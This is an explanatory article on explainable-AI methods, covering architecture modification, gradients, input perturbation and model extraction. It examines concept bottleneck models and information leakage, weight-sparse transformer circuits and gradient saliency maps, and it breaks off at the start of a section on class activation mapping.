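# Four families of explainable AI methods: architecture modification, gradients and node visualisation, input perturbation, and model extraction

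## The four families and what each one needs

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field that tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their outputs. It goes back to the 1980s, and interest revived as neural networks came into use in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, gives a typical reason for wanting explanations. If a bank refuses someone a loan, that person should be able to find out whether the refusal was based on valid criteria or on a proxy for skin colour.

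### Why open parameters do not make a model readable

A neural network consists of simple computing units, or nodes, arranged in layers. Each node multiplies every number it receives by a weight and adds up the results. It then passes on the total or, in many networks, zero if the total is negative. For example, a node in a model that scores loan applications might receive an applicant's income (3, in tens of thousands of dollars) and number of unpaid debts (2). If its weights are 0.5 and −1, the total is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the node outputs 0.

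Most of a network's parameters, the numbers set during training, are weights. Engineers choose the number of layers and nodes beforehand. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs come close to the right answers for a large set of examples. Nobody decides what any particular node will do. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) attribute the opacity of such systems to the scale and complexity of the structure that emerges during training, rather than to the programmers' plan.

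Someone who has a network's weights can redo every multiplication and still have no idea why an X-ray was classified as "fracture". Speith notes that a network whose weights are all accessible counts as transparent in one sense of the word, but is most likely not remotely understandable.

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, calls a network "inference-opaque" when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, an input leads to the output it does. To find the cause, Søgaard takes a model that people can follow, such as a small decision tree (a short series of if-then questions), and adds one suspect property at a time. Nonlinearity does not make a model opaque, since the rule that replaces negative totals with zero is no harder to understand than a simple tax system with a threshold. Size alone does. Anyone can explain the rating of a short film review by saying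 that its four positive words outweigh its two negative ones, but this kind of explanation fails once there are more relevant words than a reader can hold in short-term memory. A decision tree with a million nested conditions would be too large to follow for the same reason, however trivial each condition is.

Søgaard attributes this kind of opacity to size alone. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, give a longer list of causes, which includes the way a system's parts interact and what they call foreign representation. A network may spread a familiar concept such as "tree" over many nodes, so that no single number corresponds to it. Some networks also respond to subtle patterns in images for which people have no concept. If size were the only cause, a good summary would remove the opacity, but a foreign representation also needs translating, and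 some may have no translation. The evidence from single nodes favours the longer list. Rabiza notes in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* that a node does simple arithmetic, yet viewed in isolation it reveals little about its part in the network's behaviour.

Kästner and Crook use the term "explanation method" for an algorithmic procedure that generates explanatory information about an AI system. This information can be a heatmap over an image, a list of scores or a small decision tree. Its usefulness depends on who needs it. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose judging understanding by what it enables a person to do, and use the example of a system that ranks job applicants. A rejected applicant needs to assess whether a protected attribute such as sex influenced the rejection. An auditor needs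 to predict whether the rankings will stay fair across all applicants, and a developer who finds them unfair needs to be able to intervene in the system. A single heatmap or table of scores is unlikely to serve all three.

### The basic concepts

A *feature* is one measurable part of an input, such as a pixel, a word or an applicant's income. A *node*, also called a neuron or unit, is a computing element inside a network, like the one above that turned an income of 3 and two debts into 0.

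The remaining concepts are easier to see in a model small enough to write out. Suppose a bank scores applicants with the formula

score = 2 × income − 3 × debts.

The *gradient* is the list of rates at which an output changes as each input or internal value changes very slightly. For an output f and features x₁ to xₙ, it consists of the partial derivatives (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂xₙ). Here it is (2, −3), so each extra unit of income raises the score by 2 and each extra debt lowers it by 3.

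An *attribution* is a number for how much a feature contributed to one particular output. Contributions are measured against a *baseline*, a reference input such as a black image or an average applicant. The applicant with an income of 3 and two debts scores 0. If the average applicant has an income of 4 and one debt, the baseline score is 5. The lower income accounts for 2 points of the difference and the extra debt for 3, so the attributions are −2 and −3.

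If the baseline is instead a person with no income and no debts, the same applicant's attributions become +6 for income and −6 for debts. Income now counts in the applicant's favour, where before it counted against them. Neither the model nor the applicant has changed, so an attribution can't be interpreted without its baseline.

A feature's gradient can also differ from its attribution. In the bank's formula the gradient is the same for everyone, but in a neural network it varies from input to input. The node that output 0 would still output 0 if the applicant's income rose slightly or the debts fell slightly, so its gradient is zero for both features. Yet without the two debts the node would have output 1.5, an effect that the gradient at that point doesn't show.

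Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation covers one output, such as the refusal of a particular applicant. A *global* explanation covers the model's general behaviour, for example that debts lower the score for every applicant. A model may be understandable in only one of these ways. Speith observes that a very large decision tree may be incomprehensible as a whole even though its path for a single case is easy to trace. Kästner and Crook point out that the label "global" also covers plots of how the output changes, on average, with one feature, which do not explain how the whole model works.

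A model is explainable *ante-hoc* if its design lets people follow it, as with a decision tree of four questions. A *post-hoc* explanation comes after training, such as a heatmap that a researcher computes for a finished image classifier. According to Speith, people usually accept opaque models because readable ones do not often match their accuracy. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes this and argues for readable models wherever the stakes are high. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* cautions that reading one model does not settle how the world works, because several models often perform about equally well and have different interpretations.

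The last is *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) describes a winning entry in the PASCAL VOC image-recognition contest that identified horses by a copyright watermark on many of the horse photographs. A heatmap that marked the horse's head and legs would have looked sensible to the organisers but would have been unfaithful. Speith sees this danger in many post-hoc methods, mostly those that ignore a model's internals.

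### Where the four families come from

There is no agreed way to sort explanation methods. Samek and Müller use four headings: surrogates (simple models that stand in for the opaque one), local perturbations (where they also count gradient methods), methods that use the model's internal structure, and meta-explanations (which process the explanations other methods produce). Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2020) contribute the category of architecture modification.

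Speith compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found that such lists often mix up a method's "functioning", the way it extracts information from a model, with its result. On this view a surrogate is a result, because a researcher can produce one by perturbing inputs or by using the model's structure. Speith's proposal therefore lists perturbations, structure leveraging, architecture modification and meta-explanation under functioning, and moves surrogates elsewhere.

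The division into architecture modification, structure leveraging, input perturbation and model extraction keeps Speith's question but changes one answer, dropping meta-explanation because it gets nothing from the model directly. SpRAy, a meta-explanation method, groups a classifier's heatmaps by similarity. When researchers applied it to the horse classifier, it produced four clusters, two of which centred on the copyright tag. The finding is valuable, but SpRAy relied on another method to produce the heatmaps.

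Model extraction takes its place. Bastani and colleagues (2017) use the term for training an interpretable imitation of an opaque model. Speith's objection has some force here, since the imitation learns from answers to queries, much as perturbation methods do. The case for a separate family is practical, because extraction needs its own training run and many inputs, while a method that varies a single input needs neither. Researchers still argue over where particular methods belong, but the categories have lasted. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) lists both architecture modification and surrogate models, and *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) covers backpropagation, input perturbation and global surrogates.

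### How each family works, and the access it takes

**Architecture modification** changes the model itself. An engineer replaces one type of layer with another, or adds a part whose output people can read, and trains the new version. Some of the resulting models are explainable ante-hoc. Others, Speith notes, serve as better material for a further explanation method and are not meant for presentation themselves. In practice, retraining requires the model's code, suitable training data and computing time. It also produces new weights, so the explanation concerns the new model and may not hold for the one already in use.

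**Structure leveraging** uses a trained model's gradients and nodes without changing the model. The main tool is backpropagation, which works backward through the layers to compute how much each earlier value affects an output. Engineers use it in training to adjust the weights. On a trained image classifier, one backward pass gives the gradient of the "fracture" score with respect to every pixel. Other methods in this family study the nodes. A researcher can generate an image that maximises the value of a chosen node or output, and Samek and Müller describe how this produces a prototype of what a network has learned about a category such as "car".

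Gradient and node visualisation methods need the model's trained weights. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022) uses this requirement to separate gradient methods from perturbation methods, which need only forward passes (ordinary runs of the model from input to output). Gradient methods also work on fewer kinds of model. According to *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), most backpropagation methods of the time worked only on neural networks, and many needed access to intermediate layers or changes to the architecture. Those changes mean that this family partly overlaps with architecture modification.

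**Input perturbation** needs no access to the model's internals. In occlusion, one of the earliest versions, a researcher covers one part of an image at a time, runs the classifier again and records how far the score falls. A 224 by 224 pixel image takes 196 runs with non-overlapping 16 by 16 pixel covers, and 50,176 if each pixel is covered separately. LIME, another well-known method, perturbs an input and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs to approximate its behaviour near that input.

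Input perturbation requires only the right to send queries, and it works with any type of model. Its weakness is that the researcher must choose what to change. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* cautions that the results hold for the exact subset of features altered and the exact alteration, and do not generalise to all others. Testing every subset is rarely possible, since even an applicant with just 20 features has more than a million combinations of features that could be removed.

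**Model extraction** also works from queries, but it approximates the model's overall behaviour. A researcher collects many inputs, records the opaque model's output for each, and trains an interpretable surrogate, often a decision tree, to reproduce those outputs. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN did this for neural networks in 1995. The usual check is *fidelity*, which measures how often the surrogate's outputs agree with the original model's, for example on 95 out of 100 new applications. Fidelity is weaker than faithfulness, because two models can give the same answers but compute them differently.

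Besides queries, extraction takes a large body of representative inputs. A tree that a researcher has fitted only to applications from young salaried employees may agree with the bank's model on all of them and go badly wrong on pensioners. (In computer security, "model extraction" also names the theft of a model through its interface, which is a different subject.)

### What an outsider can do through a paid interface

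Many companies offer their models only through a paid interface that returns outputs but doesn't give customers access to the weights. This rules out architecture modification, gradients and node visualisation. Customers can still use input perturbation, though they pay for each query, and model extraction if they can find suitable inputs.

Input perturbation reveals more when the system returns a numerical score, because an outsider can see even a small effect, such as a drop from 0.81 to 0.78. If the system returns only "approved" or "refused", the outsider can detect an effect only when the answer flips.

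An outsider can roughly estimate the gradient from numerical scores by raising one feature by a small amount h and dividing the change in score by h. A colour picture 224 pixels square consists of 150,528 numbers, so repeating this for each one takes 150,529 queries, including one for the unchanged picture. Someone with the weights can compute the gradient in a single backward pass. No number of such queries gives the outsider access to the nodes between input and output.

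Access to a model does not guarantee representative inputs. Anyone who can retrain a model also has its weights, and anyone with the weights can run as many queries as their hardware allows, but they may still lack the right data. A bank has its own past applications, while a researcher who downloads published weights may have no records of the people the model is used on. Without those records, the researcher is worse placed for extraction than a paying customer who has them.

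Companies often have reasons to keep their systems opaque. Mann and colleagues list intentional concealment as a separate source of opacity, with motives that include protecting intellectual property and stopping people from gaming a system. They suggest mostly legal or institutional remedies, such as disclosure laws and open-source software. Where those are missing, outsiders can try reverse engineering, as they already have with the scoring algorithm of the German credit agency SCHUFA.

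## Architecture modification: a knee X-ray model that must name its findings

A hospital that trains its own model, unlike a customer of a paid interface, can choose an architecture that includes a step people can read. Such designs include prototype networks, which compare parts of an image with stored training examples, and class activation mapping, which needs particular final layers to produce its heatmaps.

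Osteoarthritis of the knee is a good test case because radiologists already grade it from a list of findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. An ordinary network predicts the grade directly from the pixels. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks that first estimate the findings and then compute the grade from those estimates alone. Earlier researchers had tried this approach on faces and animals, but ordinary networks soon became more accurate than their models.

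### How the bottleneck works

A *concept*, in this literature, is a property with a human name that someone can check in the input, such as "bone spurs present". A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, g, turns an image x into k numbers, one per concept. The second, f, turns those numbers into the output:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x))

The hats mark estimates of the true concepts c and the true grade y. With ten concepts, the X-ray can affect the predicted grade only through ten numbers.

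Suppose, to take an invented example, that f is

grade = 0.5 × spurs + 0.8 × narrowing

and that g gives an X-ray 2 for spurs and 1 for narrowing. The grade is 1.8. A radiologist who notices that the supposed spurs are an artefact of the image can set the first number to 0, and the grade drops to 0.8. Koh and colleagues call this a test-time intervention. An ordinary network has no single number for spurs, so the radiologist would have nothing to correct.

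The correction changes a value inside the model, but it does not show what causes what in the knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling. If swelling often accompanies arthritis, a model can use it to estimate the grade, and replacing a wrong swelling value with the right one will improve that estimate. But reducing the swelling in the patient's knee would not cure the arthritis.

Almost any neural network can become a concept bottleneck model. An engineer resizes one layer to have one node per concept and adds a penalty during training when the nodes' values differ from the concept values. Each training example therefore needs an image, its concept values and its grade. After training, the model needs only the image.

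There are three ways to train the two parts. Let L_Y be a *loss*, a number that grows with the error in the grade, and L_C the corresponding loss for one concept. "Argmin" means the parameters that make a sum as small as possible. The index i runs over the training examples and j over the concepts.

**Independent** training fits the two parts separately, and f learns from the true concept values:

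ĝ = argmin Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)

f̂ = argmin Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

**Sequential** training fits g in the same way, then freezes it and fits f to its estimates, mistakes included:

f̂ = argmin Σᵢ L_Y(f(ĝ(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

**Joint** training fits both parts at once:

f̂, ĝ = argmin Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

The number λ sets how much a concept error counts in the total loss. At zero, concept errors don't affect training and the result is an ordinary network. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training. In between, training will accept more of one kind of error to reduce the other. For example, a change to the parameters might raise the concept loss by 5 and lower the grade loss by 0.2. With λ = 1, the total rises by 4.8, so training moves away from the change. With λ = 0.01, the total falls by 0.15, so training moves towards it even though the concepts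 become less accurate.

### Knees, birds and the price in accuracy

The knee data were 36,369 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study. Radiologists had graded each knee and recorded ten findings. The grade ran from 0 to 3. For a second test, Koh and colleagues used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wings are black. The ordinary network in each test had the same architecture as the bottleneck models but did not use the concepts. The knee errors below are root mean square errors, roughly the typical distance from the true grade.

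| Model | Error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays. The sequential model needed only about a quarter as much training data to match the ordinary network, presumably because each X-ray came with ten extra labels. This fits Rudin's view that readable models need not be less accurate. On the bird task, however, the joint model made about 14% more mistakes than the ordinary network and the sequential model about 39% more, although Koh and colleagues describe the results overall as comparable.

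Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, classify concept bottlenecks as ante-hoc but distinguish them from models like small decision trees, which are readable without any special design. They expect the built-in explanation to be more faithful than a post-hoc one but warn that the constraints may reduce accuracy. The bird results support this warning.

To test corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced the model's concept estimates with the recorded true values. Correcting two of the ten knee findings cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) later reported that an independently trained f had an error of 0.16 when it received all ten true values. Most of the model's error therefore comes from misjudging the findings, which a radiologist can correct.

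However, no radiologist took part in these corrections. The bird test rested on even more generous assumptions, namely that experts never misjudge an attribute and that all birds of a species share the same attributes. Even then, a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes.

The training method also affected how much corrections helped. The independent knee model was slightly less accurate than the others without corrections but more accurate once all ten findings were right, because its second part had learned from true values. Replacing that second part, a small neural network, with a simple weighted sum made corrections less effective, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. Oddly, giving the true findings to a joint knee model with λ = 0.01 made its grades slightly less accurate.

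### Leakage

If replacing a model's predicted concept scores with the correct values makes its final predictions worse, the model must be relying on information in those scores beyond the concepts they name. Researchers call this *leakage*.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) illustrates leakage with cats and dogs. Both animals have fur and a tail, so those two concepts don't distinguish them. But g might output 0.91 for fur and 0.89 for tail whenever the picture shows a cat, and the reverse for a dog. (The figures are only for illustration.) All four scores are close to 1, so in that sense they are correct. The second part can still identify the animal by checking which score is larger, but a person who reads "fur: yes, tail: yes" can't see this. Correcting both scores to exactly 1 removes the difference, and the model can no longer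 tell the animals apart.

Margeloiu and colleagues found strong evidence of leakage in the knee data by training bottlenecks with a single concept. For one of the ten findings, the true value alone predicted the grade with an error of 0.80, while a joint model restricted to that finding had an error of 0.44. The joint model's score for the finding must therefore have carried other information about the grade. The pattern held for all ten findings, with errors between 0.44 and 0.50 for the joint models and between 0.59 and 0.80 for the true values. Independent training gave results close to those of the true values, and Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that it might be the only one of the three methods that works as intended.

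Joint training directly rewards g for passing extra information about the grade to f. Sequential training does not, because g is finished before f is trained. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage occurs anyway. They trained a model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The correct answer for both concepts was therefore always no, which is useless for telling odd from even. Accuracy should have been 50%, but the sequential model reached 69%.

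This happens because a score between 0 and 1 also measures how close an image comes to having the concept. A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, and such differences were enough for f to beat chance. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless concepts, defined by dividing the space of images at random, leaked information about the data, and that adding more of these concepts increased the leakage.

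Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned the idea into a measurement. It relies on *mutual information*, written I(a; b), which is the amount that knowing a reduces one's uncertainty about b. Leakage from the task is present when

I(ĉⱼ; y) > I(cⱼ; y)

that is, when the model's score for a concept reveals more about the answer than the true concept does. Leakage between concepts is the same comparison with another concept in place of y. In their experiments, scores built on these two comparisons predicted well how models would respond to corrections.

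They also describe how leakage could do harm. Suppose a model scores a biopsy on concepts such as tumour grade, then uses those scores to recommend cancer treatment. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. The model may then learn to encode signs of spread in the tumour-grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade would also erase that information, and the recommendation would change for reasons unrelated to the tumour's grade.

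### How far the remedies work

The obvious fix is to round every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches f, which is called using *hard* concepts. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), a model scored well on artificial data even though the concepts carried no information about the answer, and rounding brought the same kind of model back to about 50% accuracy. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random hard concepts can still capture a surprising amount about simple images, so rounding doesn't fully solve the problem.

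Hard concepts also reduce accuracy. Havasi and colleagues identified two reasons and proposed a remedy for each. One is that g estimates each concept separately, so it cannot represent that fur and scales, for example, exclude each other. They instead had g estimate the concepts in order, using the earlier estimates to make each new one.

On the bird photographs, this model named the species correctly 81.7% of the time, against 82.7% for the best leaky model. It got all 112 attributes right in 81.4% of photographs, compared with 47.9% for the leaky model. A joint model with the λ that Koh and colleagues had used for birds got them all right in 0.1%, although it named the species correctly 82.1% of the time. Average figures hide this failure. Koh and colleagues reported that their joint model got only 3.1% of individual attributes wrong, but with 112 attributes that is three or four mistakes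 in a typical photograph.

The improved model also got better with corrections, while the sequential and joint models quickly got worse. Its reported training time was about four and a half hours on one graphics processor, compared with under an hour for the ordinary bottleneck.

The other reason for the lost accuracy is that the list of concepts may be incomplete. Havasi and colleagues added a side channel, a set of extra yes-or-no nodes without names that pass on whatever the named concepts miss. Koh and colleagues had feared that such a channel would make corrections useless, but in these tests they worked almost as well as before. The side channel also makes it possible to estimate how complete the concepts are:

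C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

C is 1 when the concepts contain everything the input reveals about the answer and 0 when they contain nothing relevant. If C is low, the developer knows that an important concept is missing, but not which one.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, goes further and argues that some leakage is desirable. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model that uses nothing else will often be too inaccurate for anyone to want. Leakage is "benign", on this account, if it supplies what the concepts lack and stays out of the part of the model that a correction overwrites. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the error in the answer when all the concepts have their true values:

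L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x with every concept set to c)), y)

The test used the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A model without leakage identified 48% of species. A model with 500 extra unnamed nodes and the new term identified 73%, was about as accurate on the concepts, and improved more with corrections. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five nodes that mattered most for each species. Without the new term, the overlap was only 2.0.

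These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins corrections, but they are weaker evidence that the model explains its output. Parisini and colleagues consider a concept bottleneck interpretable if its output can be traced to the concepts and nothing else. A model that gains 25 percentage points when it has 500 unnamed nodes does not meet that standard. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that the model without leakage is less accurate and its explanation is no more complete.

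Who is right depends on what the explanation is for. A radiologist who wants to correct a wrong finding and get a more accurate grade should prefer the leaky model. An auditor who needs to know whether an applicant's sex affected a ranking can't accept a model with 500 nodes through which it might have.

### Who supplies the concepts

Labelling ten findings for each of 36,369 knees took more than 360,000 judgements by radiologists. The knee dataset already included these labels, but most datasets have none like them. Koh and colleagues suggest that adding them may be worthwhile where new cases are hard to come by, since a doctor who is already reading an X-ray needs little extra time to note the findings. The labels also need checking. The bird attributes were so inconsistent that Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the attributes that most photographs of that species showed.

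One way to reduce the labelling is to leave a trained network as it is and add a bottleneck on top. Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) call the result a post-hoc concept bottleneck model. For a concept such as stripes, researchers record the activity of the network's nodes on a set of images with stripes and a set without. A simple classifier can then find a direction in those numbers that separates the two sets. A new image's score for the concept is its position along that direction, and a small readable model computes the answer from the concept scores. This method needs some labelled examples of each concept, but not concept labels for the whole training set.

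The approach can only find concepts that the network has already learned. Koh and colleagues tested this by searching their ordinary knee network for the ten findings. The recovered findings had an error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 in the bottleneck models. On birds, 9% of the recovered attributes were wrong, compared with 3% in the bottleneck models. The small model on top also produces its own answers, so its explanations apply to the combined model rather than to the original network.

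Other researchers have a machine supply the labels. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes several such methods for images, including some that use CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption fits a picture. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that these label-free models still tend to be less accurate than opaque ones, which suggests that the concept lists are incomplete. The methods also need concepts that can be put into words and a general-purpose model that covers the field, and there may be no such model for a specialised medical task.

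### Concept bottlenecks in language models

Sun and colleagues extended the method to text. To classify reviews or news stories, they asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each category and obtained between 208 and 476 per dataset. A second model scored how closely each text matched each concept. They trained a bottleneck layer on top of an existing language model to reproduce those scores, then trained a weighted sum of the scores to predict the category. Scoring the largest dataset took 1.6 hours, whereas asking a language model about every pair of text and concept would have taken more than 266 million queries.

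On four standard datasets, the model's accuracy came within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary fine-tuned model's, and on two it was slightly higher. But this accuracy depends on a questionable correction step. Sun and colleagues set a concept's score to zero whenever the concept was listed under a category other than the text's true one. For example, if "slow service" was on the list for negative reviews, a positive review that complained about slow service was scored as not mentioning it.

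Sun and colleagues present the step as a way to remove scoring errors, and it raised accuracy by 3.5% on average. But it also puts the correct answer into the values the concept layer learns from, which is likely to cause leakage as Parisini and colleagues define it. Human raters judged that the active concepts matched the texts better than those of earlier models did, but such agreement can't rule out leakage.

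Sun and colleagues also built a version that generates text. Its concept nodes can detect a harmful request, and a user can adjust them to change the reply. *Concept Layers* (2025) criticises the approach because it depends on an outside language model for its concepts, needs a new bottleneck for every task, and places that bottleneck only at the last layer.

Guide Labs, an American company, has since trained a general-purpose language model with a bottleneck from the start. The company announced the model in *Steerling-8B* in February 2026, and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues described it in detail that August in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). To obtain concept labels on that scale, the company built a system that extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents,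 merged them into about 33,000 concepts, and trained another model to label the text.

Between the main network and the output, Steerling-8B splits its internal state into three parts: known concepts, which have names; unknown concepts, which the model learned without labels; and a residual that holds what remains. The score of each candidate token is then an exact sum:

score = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

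A user can see how much each named concept added to a word's score, and can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model. The unknown concepts and the residual also contribute to the score, so the model has the kind of side channel that Koh and colleagues worried about. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* therefore overstates the case when it describes the design as forcing every prediction through human-interpretable concepts.

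More importantly, Madsen and colleagues found that the concept module reduced performance only slightly when they trained models with and without it across a thousandfold range of computing power. The gap did not grow with scale, and the residual's share of the predictions shrank. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Its designers chose the measures of interpretability themselves, but the performance results are evidence against the assumption that interpretable designs fall further behind as models grow.

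### Sparse networks with no named concepts

A bottleneck makes one step of the network readable and leaves the rest unchanged. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to simplify the whole computation instead, without choosing any concepts in advance. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in which nearly all the weights are zero, which is equivalent to having no connection there. When a node has only a few connections, its function is easier to work out, and the network is less able to spread one concept over many nodes.

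After each ordinary update, the training method keeps the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero. It starts with all the connections and gradually removes a larger share. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

The models learned from Python code, and Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 small tasks with two possible answers each. One task is to close quoted text with the same type of mark that opened it, single or double. For each task, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, meaning a set of nodes and connections that can do the task without the rest of the network. To switch off a node, they fixed its value at its average over the training data. They switched off nodes until losing any more would raise the loss above 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 86% for the right answer.

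These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well. Switching off only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the network depends on the circuit.

The circuit for quotation marks consists of 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one node becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer uses the first node to locate the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. Nobody specified a node for "type of quotation mark" in advance, and researchers gave it that name only after seeing what it did.

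A second circuit, which decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, provided a harder test. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list should dilute the average and cause a mistake. The complete network did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure in the whole model is much better evidence that a description is faithful than plausibility alone.

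Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple and spent about a day examining each by hand. In harder tasks, concepts remained partly spread over several nodes. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights, because a weight that makes sense in one circuit may do something different in another. It found that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks.

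Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. If the total number of weights is fixed, making a model sparser makes it easier to read but worse at predicting code. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights is both easier to read and better at predicting code, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method ever to produce a leading model. The penalty that Madsen and colleagues report for a concept module is tiny by comparison, but the module makes only the final step readable, not the whole network.

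For that reason, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two with "bridges" between them, which translate the state of one network into that of the other at every layer. They then changed the sparse model's node for quotation mark type from double to single and used a bridge to transfer the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar experiment with colons at the end of a line had a weaker effect. Two edits in a four-layer network are a modest start, but no other work described here aims to explain an existing model by building a new one.

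### What stays hidden, and from whom

If a bottleneck has no side channel, the model's output depends only on findings that the user can see. If the knee model reports severe narrowing, a radiologist who disagrees after looking at the X-ray can change that finding and see how the grade responds. But how the model arrived at "severe narrowing" is as obscure as in any other network. Margeloiu and colleagues made heatmaps of which pixels affected the bird concepts and found that the score for wing pattern depended on the entire bird, even with independent training. They caution that the heatmap method may partly explain this result. Still, the design doesn't force a concept score to depend on the right part of the image, so a model can report a correct finding for the wrong reasons, as when a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag.

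The other limit, which comes with any retraining, is that the explanation may not hold for a model already in use. Koh and colleagues showed how much a bottleneck model and an ordinary network can differ, even when trained on the same pictures. They pasted each bird species onto one type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48%. The ordinary network relied more heavily on the background, and a list of wing colours and beak shapes from the bottleneck model would not have revealed this.

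## Gradient-based heatmaps: what they show on chest X-rays

A hospital that already uses a chest X-ray classifier may want to explain that model rather than a retrained replacement. Anyone with the classifier's weights can colour each pixel of the X-ray by the gradient of the "pneumonia" score with respect to that pixel. The result is called a heatmap or saliency map.

The main methods differ in which gradients they use and what they multiply those gradients by. Most were developed to fix a problem with an earlier method.

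### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from an easy case. If a classifier's score were just a weighted sum of the pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far more complicated, but for images very close to a given one its score is nearly such a sum:

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, with w = ∂S/∂I at I = I₀

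Here I is an image written as a list of pixel values, and I₀ is the X-ray in question. S is the score for one class, such as pneumonia. The gradient w contains one number per pixel, and wᵀI means multiplying each pixel value by its number in w and adding up the results. The constant b makes the two sides equal at I₀. The heatmap M then shows the size of each number without its sign:

M_ij = |w_ij|

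where i and j are the pixel's row and column. In a colour photograph, which has three numbers per pixel, M takes the largest. Nobody has to outline diseased areas, because the classifier learned from diagnoses alone.

Because the map drops the gradient's sign, a bright pixel could either raise or lower the pneumonia score. The maps also tend to be noisy, because neighbouring pixels can have very different gradients. A later method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps, which requires one backward pass per copy.

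Averaging does not cure a more serious fault, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

If a model's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1, the gradient at x = 2 is zero. x then appears not to matter, even though raising it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. The same can happen on an X-ray. If a white patch in the lung has already pushed the score as high as it can go, making the patch slightly whiter changes nothing. The plain gradient map then leaves the patch dark, even though it may be the strongest evidence in the image.

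### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Using larger regions instead of single pixels can give a cleaner map. Many image classifiers are *convolutional* networks, whose layers apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in the image. Each detector produces a grid of numbers that shows where its pattern occurs. Detectors in the last of these layers tend to respond to whole parts of objects.

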